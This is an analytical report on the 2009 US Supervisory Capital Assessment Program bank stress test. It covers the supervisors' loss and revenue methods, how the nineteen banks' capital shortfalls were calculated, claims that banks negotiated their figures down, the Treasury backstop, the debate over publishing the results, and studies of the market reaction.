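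The reviewers disagreed about this treatment. On 9 April, during the review, the body that sets American accounting standards issued guidance that gave banks more freedom to exclude losses caused by a shortage of buyers. Some staff wanted to use the new guidance because it came closer to what bondholders would actually lose. Others thought that banks in a worse recession might need cash and have to sell at very low prices. The agencies accepted the guidance in the baseline scenario but rejected it in the more adverse one. Only the more adverse scenario determined a bank's capital need, so the new guidance did not reduce that figure.

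Supervisors expected the nineteen banks to lose about $35 billion on these securities over two years. GAO found that the banks instead had a combined gain of $3.5 billion in 2009. Markets had recovered by then, so the banks never faced the conditions that had justified the stricter treatment.

### Checks on the other loans and on trading

The data and methods were different for each of the remaining items:

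| Item | Information the team used | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | Credit scores, repayment rates, use of credit limits, location | Comparison with past losses and with the other banks |
| Business loans | Industry and the bank's internal credit rating | Computer simulation of many possible patterns of default |
| Commercial property | Type of property, loan size relative to value, income relative to loan payments, location, due date | For loans due by the end of 2010, whether the borrower could refinance; for later ones, commercial loss models |
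| Other loans | The bank's losses over the past five years | Ranking of the banks by past losses |
| Trading assets | The firm's internal risk reports | Supervisors' own calculation of the price shock |

Supervisors corrected some of the banks' estimates more than others. Their results for credit cards were generally close to the banks' own. The banks' submissions on defaults by trading partners were so uneven in quality that supervisors sometimes made their own estimate. The check on "other loans" looks like the weakest, since this group mixed loans to farms, banks and governments, and most of the previous five years had been good for lenders.

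Supervisors also made rough assumptions about reserves. To find how much a bank would need at the end of 2010, they estimated its losses in 2011. Some banks had forecast how much their losses would fall that year, so supervisors averaged those forecasts and applied the result to every bank. If a bank was losing 10 percent on a type of loan in 2010 and the average expected fall was a fifth, they assumed a loss of 8 percent in 2011. For newly made loans, they used loss rates from 2007, reasoning that banks had become more careful about lending.

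Dugan thought these methods were rough because the test was so broad. The agencies had first planned to concentrate on loan losses, but the exercise grew to cover whether the whole firm could survive. They then had to forecast items such as reserves and dividends. Good methods for this did not yet exist, and some of the items hardly affected the result. Dugan thought the method was right for the crisis but not ready for routine use. His objection is reasonable, but investors in 2009 wanted to know whether these firms had enough capital, and a narrower test could not have shown that.

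### Why the lower revenue estimate won

A bank could also improve its result by forecasting more revenue, since each extra dollar would cover a dollar of losses. The revenue team compared every forecast with the bank's internal financial reports, its past revenue and the forecasts of similar banks. It also looked at how each source of income had changed with the economy and treated volatile sources as less likely to hold up in a recession.

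The Federal Reserve then used the supervisors' estimate wherever it was lower than the bank's. A bank that forecast $20 billion when supervisors expected $16 billion could use only $16 billion to absorb losses. The Federal Reserve gave no corresponding rule for raising a bank's forecast when the supervisors' estimate was higher.

A one-sided rule like this makes the result cautious even when both sides are honest. Suppose the bank's and the supervisors' estimates are each off by $2 billion, equally likely to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The lower estimate is then too high only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is too low, so on average it falls $1 billion below the true figure. The rule was still sensible, because banks had an obvious reason to be optimistic and supervisors had little time to argue.

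The teams' checks did not prevent large errors at individual banks. GAO added changes in reserves to each bank's 2009 revenue and compared the result with half of the bank's two-year estimate. Eleven banks did better and eight did worse. Goldman Sachs had $19.4 billion, compared with $9.3 billion for half its estimate. Bank of America had $29.6 billion, compared with $37.3 billion. The total for all nineteen banks was accurate partly because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

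### How the agencies shared decisions

The Federal Reserve led the exercise, but every group included members from the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC. One group of economists and supervisors wrote the scenarios and estimated industry-wide loss rates. The specialist teams then examined the banks' submissions. A Capital Assessment Group then combined the estimates, checked them for consistency across banks and decided how much capital each bank needed. The Treasury, which had promised the backstop, generally stayed out of the design and testing, although the Federal Reserve kept it informed.

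The Federal Reserve set up a voting system for disputes, but the agencies generally settled their differences by consensus. They disagreed over how to treat securities and whether to count the assets that an accounting change would soon bring back onto the banks' balance sheets. Some staff argued against counting those assets, but the more cautious view prevailed, as it had on securities. The OCC also offered its models for estimating losses on certain portfolios. Both the OCC and the FDIC told GAO that they had played an adequate part in adjusting the industry-wide loss estimates to fit each bank.

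Most banks were satisfied with the agencies' communication. Their staff could ask questions in conference calls three times a week or ask the examiners on site, and the agencies circulated answers to common questions. Supervisors showed each bank the final figures before publishing them. Officials at the agencies and the banks described the cooperation among regulators as unprecedented. This evidence comes from interviews with participants, and the regulators had a clear interest in calling their own work a success. The banks' praise is more persuasive because the same reviewers had found more than half of them short of capital.

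Banks complained that the Federal Reserve had not fully explained its loss estimates, and one of the regulators told GAO that the Federal Reserve could have shared more detail with the banks. Dugan's account suggests that a full explanation would have been hard to give. The agencies had developed the loss rates alongside the scenarios and meant them to be broadly consistent, but had not calculated the rates directly from the scenarios. Dugan thought many different loss rates could have fitted the same recession. The agencies' statistical models left a wide range of possible loss rates, and people had to choose within it. The agencies could have explained those choices more fully even without an exact formula.

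### Cooperation after the test

The three agencies did not keep working together this closely. GAO collected several examples, including the Federal Reserve's decision to lower GMAC's capital requirement without the OCC and the FDIC. The Federal Reserve held an internal meeting on the lessons of the exercise, but by September 2010 the three agencies had not met as a group to discuss what had worked.

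By then regulators had also started new horizontal examinations. One covered how the 28 largest bank holding companies assessed their own capital needs, and another covered bonuses and other incentive pay at 25 large ones. The OCC and the FDIC said that cooperation was worse than in 2009, especially in designing the examinations. The FDIC complained that the Federal Reserve had left it out of meetings to draw up the overall findings on pay, and that it then had trouble obtaining those findings. The Federal Reserve replied that the FDIC had helped with the findings for companies that owned an FDIC-supervised bank, and had since received information about the rest.

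That reply shows that the old division of responsibilities had returned. The Federal Reserve involved the FDIC where the FDIC supervised one of the company's banks, whereas in 2009 staff from all three agencies had examined all nineteen companies. The 2009 arrangement had depended on a joint public commitment and a deadline in the middle of a crisis. GAO recommended including all relevant regulators in the design, conduct and results of later joint examinations, and the Federal Reserve agreed.

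## From loss estimates to a capital requirement

Supervisors estimated that in the more adverse scenario JPMorgan Chase would lose $97.4 billion and Citigroup $104.7 billion. Yet they found that JPMorgan needed no more capital and that Citigroup had been $92.6 billion short at the end of 2008. JPMorgan had more revenue to offset its losses and had already written down many of the loans it acquired in mergers. It also started with $87.0 billion of Tier 1 common capital, compared with Citigroup's $22.9 billion. American Express also needed no more capital, although its loan loss rate of 14.3 percent was the highest of the nineteen banks.

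### The calculation

The Federal Reserve described the calculation in the paper that gave the results on 7 May. For each bank, supervisors took these steps, using the more adverse scenario:

1. They started with the estimated losses for 2009 and 2010 and subtracted write-downs that the bank had already taken on loans acquired in mergers.
2. They subtracted the bank's other resources, meaning its revenue after running costs, minus any addition to its loan-loss reserve.
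3. They adjusted the remaining loss for tax, at an average rate of 35 percent.
4. They deducted the after-tax loss and two years of dividends on preferred stock from the bank's capital at the end of 2008.
5. They divided the result by the bank's risk-weighted assets at the end of 2008, plus the assets that the coming accounting change would return to its balance sheet.

A bank failed if its projected Tier 1 capital at the end of 2010 was below 6 percent of risk-weighted assets, or its projected Tier 1 common capital was below 4 percent. It then had to add enough common equity, called the SCAP buffer, to reach both levels. The agencies did not intend the buffer as a permanent new standard, so a bank could use it to absorb losses if the recession came.

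A bank that loses $10 billion before tax may eventually save $3.5 billion in taxes, but only if it later earns taxable profits. Capital rules therefore limit how much of this expected saving the bank can count as capital. The loss reduces the bank's capital by $6.5 billion if all of the saving counts, and by the full $10 billion if none does.

Some of the other assumptions favoured the banks and some did not. Supervisors assumed that banks would pay no dividends on common stock, although Wells Fargo declared 34 cents a share, or about $1.4 billion, in the first quarter of 2009. But supervisors also ignored new business and counted only the assets that banks held at the end of 2008. Bank officials told GAO that new loans were generally safer because banks had tightened their lending standards, so ignoring them made future capital look too low. Some officials also objected that building a reserve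 for 2011 made banks raise capital for a third year of losses. They were right about the effect, but a bank that ended 2010 with an empty reserve would not have been able to keep lending.

### Wells Fargo as an example

The published table contains most of the figures needed to repeat the calculation. For Wells Fargo, it works as follows:

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Estimated losses, 2009 and 2010 | 86.1 |
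| Minus merger write-downs already taken | 23.7 |
| Minus revenue after reserve building | 60.0 |
| Loss before tax | 2.4 |
| Loss after tax at 35 percent | 1.6 |
| Tier 1 common capital, end of 2008 | 33.9 |
| Tier 1 common capital after the loss | 32.3 |
| Capital needed: 4 percent of $1,082.3 billion | 43.3 |
| Gap | 11.0 |

If none of the tax saving counts, the gap is $11.8 billion. The Federal Reserve's figure was $17.3 billion, so $5.5 to $6.3 billion must come from inputs it did not publish.

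Preferred dividends could explain most of this. Wells Fargo (2009) reported paying $661 million of them in the first quarter, including $372 million to the Treasury. Eight quarters at that rate come to $5.3 billion, which raises the gap to between $16.2 and $17.1 billion. Assets returning to the balance sheet could account for the rest. At a requirement of 4 percent, each extra $25 billion of risk-weighted assets adds $1 billion to the capital a bank needs, so an increase of roughly $5 to $27 billion, at most 2.5 percent of Wells Fargo's total, would be enough. Other combinations of dividends, assets and tax treatment would also give $17.3 billion, and an outsider could not tell which one the supervisors had used.

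More than half of Wells Fargo's gap existed before the agencies applied the recession scenario. At the end of 2008, the bank's Tier 1 common capital was 3.1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, which left it $9.4 billion below the 4 percent line. Citigroup, at 2.3 percent, was the only other bank that started below the line. Wells Fargo would have comfortably passed the test of total Tier 1 capital, with about 7.3 percent at the end of 2010 even after the estimated dividends. The agencies' choice of common equity as a second measure therefore affected the bank's result more than any single loss rate did.

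### How much outsiders could reproduce

Anyone with a calculator could have repeated this rough calculation for the other banks on the evening of 7 May. It omits preferred dividends and returning assets, yet it produces a shortfall at the ten banks that the agencies found short and at none of the other nine. The result is the same whether all or none of the tax saving is counted, although BB&T passes by only $0.2 billion if none is.

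The amounts are much harder to reproduce. In the table below, the lower end of each rough estimate counts the full tax saving and the upper end counts none. The last two columns give the final requirement, after changes in early 2009, and the capital each bank had raised by the November deadline, according to GAO.

| Bank | Rough estimate of gap ($bn) | Published gap, end of 2008 ($bn) | Final SCAP buffer ($bn) | Raised by 9 November ($bn) |
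|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 22.6–39.7 | 46.5 | 33.9 | 35.9 |
| Citigroup | 53.2–72.6 | 92.6 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Fifth Third | 1.9–3.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| GMAC | 2.1–5.5 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| KeyCorp | 1.3–2.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Morgan Stanley | 2.8–7.2 | 8.3 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| PNC | 0.5–1.6 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Regions | 0.9–3.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| SunTrust | 1.7–4.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
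| Wells Fargo | 11.0–11.8 | 17.3 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Total | 98–152 | 185.0 | 74.6 | 76.6 |

For four regional banks, the published gap falls within the rough range. For the other six it is higher, by at least $20 billion at Citigroup. So an outsider could check which banks had failed and whether the smaller figures were plausible, but had to take the largest figure partly on trust. The Federal Reserve could have fixed this by publishing only three more lines for each bank: preferred dividends, returning assets and the tax saving it had counted.

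### From $599 billion to $74.6 billion

The supervisors estimated losses of $599.2 billion for all nineteen banks. Merger write-downs had already covered $64.3 billion of this, and the banks had other resources of $362.9 billion, which left a loss of $172 billion before tax. The banks started with $412.5 billion of Tier 1 common capital and needed about $313 billion to meet the 4 percent test. If they had been one bank, it would have been roughly $12 billion to $72 billion short.

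The published gap was $185 billion, mainly because one bank's spare capital cannot cover another bank's losses. JPMorgan would have ended 2010 with well over $20 billion more than it needed, but Citigroup could not have used that surplus. This is a good reason to calculate capital needs bank by bank, even when the purpose is to protect the whole system.

Almost all of the $185 billion was a shortage of common equity rather than of total Tier 1 capital. Most of the ten banks had enough Tier 1 capital, but too much of it was preferred stock. In the final figures, only GMAC ($9.1 billion) and Regions ($400 million) also needed new Tier 1 capital.

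The $185 billion was also a figure for the end of 2008. By May, some banks had sold businesses or agreed to sell them, some had issued shares, and many had together earned almost $20 billion more in the first quarter than was assumed in the more adverse scenario. Supervisors credited the ten banks with $110.4 billion for these changes, which reduced the requirement to $74.6 billion.

Citigroup accounts for $87.1 billion of that credit. On 27 February, two days after the test began, it announced an offer to exchange preferred stock for common stock. The exchange made up most of the $58.1 billion listed for Citigroup under other capital actions in the results. Another $29.0 billion came from further transactions and the first quarter's results. The two amounts reduced Citigroup's gap from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion.

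An exchange of this kind brings in no money. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of common stock and $10 billion of preferred stock, and the holders of $6 billion of the preferred accept common stock instead. The bank still has $15 billion of capital, but $11 billion of it is now common. Its depositors have no more protection, but the bank owes fewer preferred dividends, and the former preferred holders now share in losses from the start. Citigroup's Tier 1 common ratio similarly rose from 2.3 to 9.8 percent between the end of 2008 and the end of 2009, while its total Tier 1 ratio fell from 11.9 to 11.7 percent.

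GMAC's figure instead rose from $6.7 billion to $11.5 billion. GAO explains that supervisors had chosen a cautious figure because General Motors and Chrysler, whose cars GMAC financed, might go bankrupt, and nobody knew how much that would cost GMAC.

### Did the banks bargain their figures down?

Two days after the results came out, *Banks Won Concessions on Stress Tests* (Enrich, Fitzpatrick and Eckblad, 2009), a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, suggested that some of the reductions were concessions. It described two weeks of "intense bargaining" after the Federal Reserve showed the banks its preliminary findings. People with direct knowledge of the process said at least half of the banks had objected. Some argued that they would earn more or cut costs further than supervisors assumed, and others wanted credit for deals they had not yet completed. The chairman of Wells Fargo had publicly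 called the tests "asinine", and officials worried that the bank might sue.

The article reported these changes:

- Bank of America's gap fell from more than $50 billion to $33.9 billion. Its spokesman attributed the change to first-quarter results and to errors by the regulators, and denied that it was lobbying.
- Citigroup's fell from about $35 billion to $5.5 billion after executives persuaded the Federal Reserve to count pending transactions.
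- Wells Fargo's fell from $17.3 billion to $13.7 billion.
- Fifth Third's fell from $2.6 billion to $1.1 billion, partly because it was selling part of a business.
- SunTrust's fell to $2.2 billion after the bank found mathematical errors in the Federal Reserve's work.
- PNC expected to need nothing until the morning of the announcement, when the Federal Reserve told it that it was $600 million short.

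Officials replied that they had listened to the banks without weakening the test, and had told some other banks to raise more than the preliminary figures indicated. Enrich and colleagues themselves noted that examiners normally show a bank their preliminary findings and revise them after hearing its response. The New Republic's *Why The Final Stress-test Number Came Down* found the story unsurprising because the government had summarised the outcome of these negotiations in its own report.

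The official table mostly supports that view. The starting figures reported for Wells Fargo and Fifth Third match their published gaps for the end of 2008. Citigroup's $35 billion also fits, because subtracting $58.1 billion of other capital actions from its published gap of $92.6 billion leaves $34.5 billion. In all three cases, the supposed concession is the adjustment that the Federal Reserve disclosed. Bank of America's published starting figure, however, was $46.5 billion, so if the first estimate was above $50 billion, at least $3.5 billion was removed without public explanation. Correcting an error would be a good reason to remove it, but the results do not mention one.

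The Federal Reserve may still have treated some banks generously. It published one combined figure per bank for capital actions and first-quarter results, with an extra line for Citigroup and Bank of America, so readers could not see how much credit a bank received for completed sales, for sales it had only agreed to, or for a good quarter. The newspaper's evidence is also limited because it rests largely on unnamed people, some of them probably at banks that wanted to look tough or unfairly treated.

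In a statement carried by Global Custodian, Wells Fargo argued that its first-quarter earnings before loan losses were about 25 percent above the quarterly average that the Federal Reserve had assumed. The published figures are roughly consistent with this, since the assumed $60 billion over eight quarters is $7.5 billion a quarter, and the bank had just earned $9.2 billion. But one good quarter is weak evidence about two years of deep recession, and supervisors had already adjusted for it. The bank also complained that it would have been well above 4 percent if it had not written off almost $40 billion of loans when it acquired Wachovia, another large bank, at the end of 2008. This argument is even weaker, because without the write-offs Wells Fargo would have started with more capital but faced larger losses on the same loans during the test.

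The choice of capital measure may have mattered more than the bargaining. Many analysts had expected the Federal Reserve to use tangible common equity, which also deducts losses on securities that a bank has not yet sold. Gerard Cassidy, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, calculated that this would have added more than $68 billion to the combined shortfall, nearly doubling it. The Federal Reserve had a reasonable case for its own measure, because it was closer to existing capital rules and the loss estimates already covered securities whose issuers might not pay in full. However, the Federal Reserve's method paper had not stated the required ratios, so critics could suspect that it had chosen the measure after seeing the results.

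### The backstop

Under the Treasury's backstop, the Capital Assistance Program, a bank could sell the Treasury convertible preferred stock, which would become common stock if the bank needed it to satisfy supervisors. Supervisors counted this stock towards the SCAP buffer. The Federal Reserve (2009) called the programme a "bridge to private capital" when it announced the results.

The programme could also work without new public money. The Treasury already held $216 billion of ordinary preferred stock in the nineteen banks from earlier rescues, and it was willing to consider exchanging this for convertible preferred stock. Such an exchange could make up the shortfall at a bank that had plenty of Tier 1 capital but too little common equity.

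Hirtle and colleagues stress that money was available however large a gap the supervisors found. This affected the examiners as well as the markets. If a large bank is insolvent and nobody can rescue it, supervisors who publish that finding may cause the collapse they fear, so they have a strong reason to find a smaller problem. A credible source of capital weakens that reason but doesn't remove it, because every extra dollar of shortfall might still have cost the Treasury money and embarrassed it.

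No bank used the programme, mainly because investors were willing to buy bank shares, and the Treasury closed it on 9 November. On 8 May, the day after the results, Wells Fargo set out to sell $6 billion of shares and sold $7.5 billion. Morgan Stanley sold $4 billion of shares the same day, more than twice its requirement. By the end of September, every bank except GMAC had met its requirement. Another reason is that supervisors had already given Citigroup credit for its pending exchange, which kept much of the largest gap out of the final requirement. If Citigroup had needed to raise $92.6 billion from the public in six months, it would probably have used the programme.

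### How the banks filled their gaps

Each bank's main supervisor had to approve its plan for raising capital, after consulting the FDIC and the Treasury. A Federal Reserve (2009) statement on the day of the November deadline gave the main sources of the new common equity:

| Source | $ billion |
|---|---|
| New common shares and similar securities | 39 |
| Exchanges of preferred for common stock | 23 |
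| Sales of businesses and portfolios | 9 |
| Total of these | 71 |

The Federal Reserve put the full increase at more than $77 billion. The other $6 billion or so came from lower dividends, shares issued to employee stock plans and revenue above the supervisors' forecast. GAO's breakdown lists such actions at only three banks: Regions, SunTrust and Wells Fargo. Wells Fargo probably accounted for most of the $6 billion. According to GAO, it raised $8.6 billion in the May offering, and if that was its only share sale before the deadline, about $5.1 billion of its $13.7 billion came from other actions. GAO's total for the ten banks is $76.6 billion, slightly below the Federal Reserve's, and neither agency explains the difference.

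The total exceeded the required $74.6 billion, but GMAC had raised only $4.6 billion of the $11.5 billion it needed. The other nine banks raised $72.0 billion against a requirement of $63.1 billion, and Morgan Stanley accounted for more than half of their excess.

The composition of the nineteen banks' capital changed far more than the total amount during 2009. Tier 1 common capital rose by 51 percent, from $412.5 billion to $621.9 billion. Total Tier 1 capital rose by 1.1 percent, partly because nine of the banks bought back their preferred stock from the Treasury in June. Risk-weighted assets fell by 4.3 percent, which improved the capital ratios slightly, but GAO found that the ratios improved mainly because common equity increased.

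### GMAC's separate rescue

GMAC could not raise enough from private investors, so the Treasury provided capital from the part of its rescue fund set aside for the car industry rather than from the Capital Assistance Program. In May the Federal Reserve had expected GMAC to need $5.6 billion from the Treasury. It later reduced that figure by $1.8 billion, mainly because the bankruptcies of General Motors and Chrysler had cost GMAC less than supervisors feared. No other bank had its requirement lowered after the results.

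On 30 December the Treasury put $3.8 billion into GMAC. FI Magazine reported that $2.54 billion of this bought trust preferred securities, which count towards Tier 1 capital but not Tier 1 common, and $1.25 billion bought convertible preferred stock. The Treasury also converted $3.0 billion of convertible stock it already held into common equity, and exchanged $5.25 billion of its ordinary preferred stock for convertible preferred stock. At the end of 2009, GMAC's total Tier 1 ratio was 14.2 percent, among the highest of the nineteen banks, but its Tier 1 common ratio had fallen from 6.4 to 4.9 percent, the lowest.

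## Publishing each bank's result and the effect on confidence

On 24 April 2009 the agencies published their method, gave the nineteen banks their preliminary results and asked them to keep the figures secret. *Should bank stress test results be public* (Hennessey, 2009) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the regulators planned to release results on 4 May but had not decided how much to disclose. They published the results on 7 May, with a table of figures for each bank. Examiners normally kept such findings confidential, and officials had argued about whether to make an exception.

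### The argument over confidentiality

Fear of bank runs is one reason for secrecy. Another is that bankers may speak more frankly to examiners who will keep what they hear confidential. *Disclosure of stress test results*, a working paper, examines this argument with a formal model. In the model, a regulator that wants honest answers has to be lenient with banks that admit to problems. The banks' uninsured lenders expect this leniency and set their interest rates accordingly, which makes honest answers harder to get. A regulator that publishes its findings must instead spend more on monitoring, and it requires too much capital. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* raises a similar concern that publishing the results of routine annual examinations could make it harder for supervisors to collect information.

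The 2009 exercise is a poor test of this concern. The banks submitted their estimates in early March, about seven weeks before regulators decided how much to publish, so they could not tailor their answers to a known form of disclosure, as banks in a repeated test could.

Federal Reserve officials debated at length whether to publish results for individual banks, according to Tarullo. Some feared that disclosure would badly hurt the weaker banks. Other countries that ran stress tests had not published such results, so there was little experience to draw on. The Federal Reserve's stated reason for publishing, given in its results paper, was that greater clarity about the process and findings would help reduce uncertainty and restore confidence.

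Hennessey, who had been a White House economic adviser until January 2009, reached the same conclusion because he saw a small chance of a panic and a much larger chance that markets would only be somewhat better informed. He also thought policymakers easily overestimate how much control they have, and he doubted that the regulators could keep the results secret for ten days. That doubt deserves some weight, because nineteen banks and more than 150 officials knew at least some of the figures. A leaked figure for one bank would have reached investors without the method or the other banks' figures to compare it with.

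### What the agencies released and withheld

The agencies released the information in three stages. They published the method on 24 April. On 6 May, according to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, they described the capital measures they had used and previewed what they would disclose. They published the results at 5 p.m. on 7 May, after the stock market had closed.

Each bank's table showed its capital and risk-weighted assets at the end of 2008, its estimated losses, its other resources, and the capital it had to add. It listed the losses in eight lines, five of them for particular types of loan, and gave a loss rate for each of those types, so readers could compare one bank's credit card losses with another's.

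But the agencies withheld much of the detail they had collected. For example, the public saw one figure for all first mortgages instead of one for each of the three types on the banks' forms. The published estimates were the supervisors' own, so nobody outside could see how far the supervisors had corrected each bank's submission. The agencies also published no results for individual banks under the baseline scenario. The chairman defended the limits as a way to respect legitimate confidentiality concerns.

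Investors could at least compare the total with other forecasts. The supervisors' two-year loan loss rate was 9.1 percent. The chairman cited an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that implied about 8 percent, and a rating agency's estimate of about 4.75 percent a year, or 9.5 percent over two years. The comparison is loose because the IMF had estimated losses over the whole life of the loans, but the official figure was fairly close to outside estimates.

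### Why Tarullo thought disclosure worked

Tarullo argued in 2010 that investors had vindicated the decision, and he gave three reasons.

- Most investors believed the results. The agencies had explained their assumptions and methods, and had reached different verdicts on different banks.
- Investors had been very uncertain, and some feared the worst. The results reassured them that the largest banks' capital needs would be manageable even in a severe recession.
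- The Treasury had promised capital to any tested bank that could not raise enough privately.

Only the first reason is about how the agencies disclosed the results. The second depends on what the results were and when they came out, and the third on public money. If the supervisors had found a gap of $500 billion, the same openness might have frightened investors. GAO reported that some observers thought publishing sensitive findings without a government backstop could cause runs, especially on weaker banks.

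### The theory of disclosure

*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) reviews the economic theory for and against disclosure. Disclosure can discipline banks because managers take fewer risks when they expect investors to charge a risky bank more for funding or refuse to provide it. The American savings and loan associations of the 1980s show what can happen without disclosure. They had made fixed-rate mortgages, and the rates they paid depositors then rose above the rates they earned. Their accounts still showed the mortgages at their original value, so the losses emerged slowly. Earlier disclosure might have made the eventual clean-up cheaper.

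Disclosure can also discipline supervisors. A regulator that has to publish its findings cannot as easily hide a bank's weakness, so depositors have less reason to suspect a cover-up. Goldstein and Sapra suggest that the 2009 test may have succeeded largely for this reason, because supervisors had to say in advance what a bank needed to pass and what would happen if it failed. The Treasury did set out the consequences of failure in February, but the agencies explained the capital measures only on 6 May, one day before the results.

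In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell showed that better information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average, as long as she is the only one deciding and the facts do not depend on what she is told. The case against disclosure is that banking meets neither condition. Managers change what they do when they know outsiders will see the result, and a bank's lenders have to consider what other lenders will do as well as the state of the bank.

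Publishing a bank's result can lead to a run. A bank makes long-term loans with money that its lenders can withdraw quickly. A lender who believes the bank is sound may still withdraw if she expects others to do so, since the last to leave may not be repaid. Because lenders know that everyone else has seen the published figure too, they may give it more weight than their own research, and a modest shortfall could set off a run that the facts do not justify.

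Goldstein and Sapra describe three other drawbacks of publishing results. Managers may pass up good long-term loans for worse ones that improve the next test result. Investors may do less research of their own, so supervisors learn less from market prices. Banks may also lose the chance to insure each other against bad luck, a problem known as the Hirshleifer effect after the economist who described it in 1971. Similarly, if everyone knew in advance which houses would burn, the owners who most needed insurance could not buy it.

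A model by Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner, which Goldstein and Sapra summarise, shows when this matters for banks. Suppose a bank suffers extra damage, such as a run, if its assets turn out to be worth less than $100. The regulator knows roughly what each bank's assets are worth, but neither the banks nor investors do. The final value may differ slightly from the regulator's figure by chance.

Suppose three banks have assets worth $130, $110 and $90. Because the average is $110, all three can exchange their uncertain assets for a fixed amount above $100 if the regulator discloses nothing, and all are safe. If the regulator publishes the figures, nobody will make that exchange with the $90 bank, so disclosing nothing is better in this case.

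Now suppose the values are $110, $90 and $85. The average is only $95, so without disclosure no bank, not even the strongest, can obtain the protection it needs against bad luck. If the regulator publishes all three figures, only the $110 bank can insure itself. But if the regulator says only that the first two banks belong to a stronger group, their average is $100 and both can be protected. In bad times, therefore, partial disclosure is better than either full disclosure or none. But if banks know their own values, strong banks have a reason not to join weak ones, and the regulator has to disclose more to keep them in.

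In 2009 the agencies published much more than a list of strong and weak banks. The Treasury had promised to protect the weak banks, which removed much of the harm of exposing them. Under the model, publishing this much would have been a mistake if those banks had depended on other banks for protection. Banks also had little incentive to prepare for the test, because supervisors used balance sheets from 31 December 2008, about six weeks before the test was announced. Regular tests in normal times don't automatically have either safeguard.

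### What investors already knew

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, examined whether the test gave investors new information. They studied the eighteen tested banks with publicly traded shares, which excluded GMAC. The test found capital gaps at nine of them.

Peristiani and colleagues used an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return expected from that day's market. They first measured how closely each bank's shares had followed an index of financial companies between July 2006 and June 2007, before the crisis. If a bank's shares usually moved by 1.2 percent when the index moved by 1 percent, they would be expected to fall by 6 percent when the index fell by 5 percent. If they fell by only 2 percent, the abnormal return would be plus 4 percentage points. The researchers added up these abnormal returns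 over three trading days around each of four events.

The table gives their results in percent. In each cell, the first figure counts all banks equally and the second gives more weight to banks with a higher market value.

| Group | Announcement, 9–11 February | Clarification, 23–25 February | Method, 23–27 April | Results, 6–8 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine banks with gaps | -1.2 / 1.2 | 24.6 / 16.8 | -3.9 / 2.4 | 12.8 / 10.1 |
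| Nine banks without gaps | -1.3 / -0.4 | 1.9 / -0.1 | 3.2 / 0.5 | 3.1 / -2.2 |
| Next fifty largest banks, not tested | -4.3 / -1.1 | -0.2 / -1.0 | -5.4 / -3.0 | 2.5 / -0.3 |

Share prices reacted most in late February, before the banks had submitted their estimates. On 23 February the government indicated that it expected the banks to stay in private hands. The next day Bernanke told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise a bank when it "just isn't necessary", and on 25 February the Treasury published the terms of the backstop. The shares of banks that later turned out to have capital gaps rose sharply, while the other tested banks' shares hardly moved.

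Investors had apparently worked out which banks were weak, since these promises mattered most to banks that might need help. Share prices also suggest this, because the two groups had begun to diverge around 10 January, a month before the test was announced. When the results came out, the banks without gaps showed no consistent reaction, which suggests that their success did not surprise investors. This last piece of evidence is weaker than it seems, because the two averages for these banks are both statistically significant but have opposite signs.

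Shares of the banks with capital shortfalls rose 10 to 13 percent on the results. In *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity*, Morgan and his co-authors (2011) write that they had expected these shares to fall, because a shortfall should be bad news for shareholders. They attribute the gains to investors having feared larger shortfalls. The shortfalls totaled $75 billion, while forecasts had ranged from $100 billion to $200 billion.

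That comparison may mislead, because the $185 billion gap at the end of 2008 was within the forecast range. If the forecasters were forecasting that figure, the supervisors' estimate was close to what they expected, and the pleasant surprise was how much of the gap the banks had already filled.

To test whether the size of each gap was news, Peristiani and colleagues needed to know what investors had expected. They used each bank's abnormal return in late February as a stand-in, reasoning that a bank with a larger expected gap would have gained more from the promises. Banks with larger February gains did in fact tend to have larger gaps in May. Without this adjustment, the size of the gap explained almost nothing about the May returns. With it, their simpler equation was:

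May return = -0.67 - 1.09 × gap + 1.06 × February return

The returns are in percent. Peristiani and colleagues do not state the unit for the gap, but the averages in their tables fit only if it is tenths of a percent of the bank's assets. For a bank that gained 20 percent in February, the equation predicts a May return of about 15 percent if the gap was 0.5 percent of its assets, and about 4 percent if the gap was 1.5 percent. So a larger gap predicted a lower return once the equation allowed for what investors had expected.

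Peristiani and colleagues conclude that banks are only partly opaque, since investors knew which banks had capital gaps but not how large the gaps were. The evidence that investors knew which banks had gaps is fairly strong. The claim that they didn't know the size of the gaps rests on eighteen banks and an indirect measure of expectations. The equation's good fit also comes mainly from the February returns, and the same banks may have risen on both occasions for another reason. The shares of a bank close to failure can swing much more with the market than they did in 2006, so a method based on calmer times may count part of an ordinary market gain as abnormal.

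The published method also seems to have affected banks outside the test. Shares in the next fifty largest banks had abnormal losses of 3 to 5 percent around its release. Peristiani and colleagues suggest that the method may have shown how investors or regulators would judge those banks. If so, disclosure about nineteen companies exposed others that had not been promised specific support and had no chance to explain their figures.

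### Default insurance, new shares and later studies

Shareholders and lenders could have welcomed the February statements for different reasons. Generous backstop terms mainly helped existing shareholders, who would keep more of the bank if the Treasury invested. A promise not to nationalise also helped lenders, who might have taken losses in a government takeover.

Peristiani and colleagues therefore looked at credit default swaps, contracts that insure lenders against a borrower's default. The annual price of this insurance, the spread, rises when investors think default is more likely. In late February, spreads at the banks with gaps fell by an estimated 0.29 to 0.45 percentage points relative to the other tested banks, so the promise not to nationalise probably accounts for part of the reaction. In the larger estimate, however, more than half the difference came from rising spreads at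 the banks without gaps.

When the results came out, spreads at the banks with gaps fell by another 0.59 percentage points relative to the others, or $59,000 a year on a $10 million contract. The results seem to have reassured lenders as well as shareholders, although the comparison covers only fifteen banks.

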